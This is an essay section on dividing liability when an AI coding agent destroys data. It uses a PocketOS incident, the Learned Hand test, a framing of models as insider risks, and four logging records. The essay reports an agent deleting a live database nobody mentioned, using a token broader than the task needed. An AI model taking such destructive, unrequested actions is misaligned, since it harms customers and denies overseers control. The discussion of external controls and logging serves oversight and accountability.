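### User, company, vendor, or whoever had control

Holding the user responsible is the simplest scheme, and it's fair when she ordered the harmful act or knowingly switched off a safeguard. As a general rule, it requires more attention than people have. Her employer and the vendor also benefit if an investigation blames only her, while she has reasons to blame the agent. Her employer usually writes the report, so these biases are unlikely to cancel out. The scheme needs an exact record of what she asked for and what she saw when she approved the action.

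The company that deploys an agent is better placed to prevent accidents because it decides what the agent can reach, who reviews its work and where the backups are. It also decides how much people use the agent. Engadget reports that Amazon had set a goal of 80% weekly use for its own tools. A company that presses its staff to use an agent can't fairly hold them responsible for the accidents. Company liability also greatly helps outsiders because it requires little evidence from them. A car rental firm that has lost its bookings, for example, shouldn't have to find out whether the model, the token or the founder was at fault.

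After a firm has compensated its customers, it may still look for an employee to discipline. This blame can be self-serving, because "user error" is easier for the firm to admit than a bad access policy. To check a finding of user error, an outsider would need records of who granted each permission and what the company had told its staff to do.

Only vendors can change how a model behaves by default, and they see accidents across thousands of customers. But they don't know which of a customer's databases is live. If vendors paid for all the harm, customers would have less reason to be careful, and experiments suggest that people already use a machine's involvement to excuse themselves. Vendors, in turn, will tend to blame the customer's setup. Holding vendors responsible requires records of the model version, the hidden instructions that came with the tool, and every decision by a reviewing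 program.

Dividing responsibility by who controlled what sounds fairest, but PocketOS shows how hard it is to do.

| Missing safeguard | Who could have provided it |
|---|---|
| A model that asks before deleting something nobody mentioned | Anthropic |
| A block on destructive commands | Cursor |
| A token that could only manage web addresses | Railway, by making the choice clearer, or PocketOS, by choosing one |
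| A token stored where the agent couldn't find it | PocketOS |
| A delay before a deletion became final | Railway |
| A recent backup that the customer could restore itself | PocketOS or Railway |

Almost any one of these would have prevented the crisis. Each party can therefore truthfully point out that another could have stopped it, and causation alone can't divide the bill. Courts in the United States sometimes also ask what a precaution would have cost. In a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is careless if

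$$B < pL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the chance of the accident without it and $L$ the loss.

An invented example shows why the test often holds platforms responsible. Suppose one hosting customer in 5,000 suffers an accidental deletion each year and loses $100,000. The expected annual loss is $20 per customer. A host with 50,000 customers could prevent $1 million in losses a year by delaying deletions, so it should do this if the cost is lower than that. A customer who instead had an engineer read every command could justify spending only $20 a year, which pays for 20 minutes at $60 an hour.

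This scheme is also the most exposed to self-serving judgement, because each party has to estimate how much control it had after learning how things turned out. Agreeing in contracts and internal policies on how to divide responsibility, before anyone knows who will need an excuse, would help. An investigator independent of all the parties would also help.

### Treating a model as a possible bad insider

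In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat a model like an employee with access to important systems, who might make mistakes or be compromised. He said they should limit what the model can reach, using controls outside it, and keep tamper-proof records of what it does. He also argued that no model should check its own work, that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and that companies should tell the people affected when a system fails.

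Nadella doesn't say who should pay for harm, but he writes that a vendor's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for what its AI does, which puts his proposal close to company liability. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) objected that the cost and liability would then fall on buyers. The objection has some force, since Microsoft sells AI to those buyers and gains if they accept the cost. But Microsoft's interest doesn't make the engineering advice wrong. A control outside the model, such as a token limited to web addresses, would have saved PocketOS's data whatever the agent tried to do.

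The emergency brake would have helped less. Nine seconds isn't long enough for anyone to notice a deletion and stop it, and 103 seconds is hardly long enough either. A brake might even shift more blame onto the human operator, because people blame a human more when a machine has a manual mode, even if the human had no time to use it. A company that installs a brake should therefore state in advance which failures it expects a person to catch.

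An employee usually cares about being dismissed for carelessness, but a model has no job to lose, so the threat of punishment has to fall on a person. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that organisations decide separately how capable someone is and what she may sign for, and keep a register of who holds which authority. He suggests listing agents on it too. If each entry also named the person who granted the authority, a company would know whom to ask about an agent's access before anything went wrong.

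### Four records

All of these schemes depend on evidence, and the most useful evidence is a log made before anyone had a reason to influence its contents. Four records are enough for most disputes.

| Record | What it should contain | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's exact words and the project's standing rules | Whether she ordered the act or only named a goal |
| Permission | What the agent could reach, who allowed it and when | Whether someone gave it power it didn't need |
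| Approval | The prompt as she saw it, how long she took and how many came before, or the reviewing program's decision | Whether anyone had a real chance to object |
| Action | The command, its target, the model version and the result | What happened, and whether it matched the approval |

An outsider claiming against a company may need only the last of the four, but all four are needed to divide the cost among the company, its employee and the vendor.

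The party that holds a log may prefer to lose it, so the law has to penalise a failure to produce evidence. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada relied on contract terms without producing them, and lost that defence. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal assumed that this evidence would not have helped the airline. European courts will have to presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence it must disclose, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. A company could adopt the same rule internally, so that a missing approval record counts against whoever runs the approval system rather than the person who clicked to approve.

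Suppose the engineer's company had kept all four records. The instruction reads "clear out the old tables". The permission record shows that another team had given her test session the password to the live database in March. The approval record shows that the prompt, the forty-first that day, included a command but no database name, and that she answered it in two seconds. The action record confirms that the agent ran exactly what she approved. Given these facts, the company should pay its customers and take back the password. It could also reasonably complain to the vendor about the prompt. The engineer answered too quickly, but spending another minute on the prompt wouldn't have revealed that the records were live.
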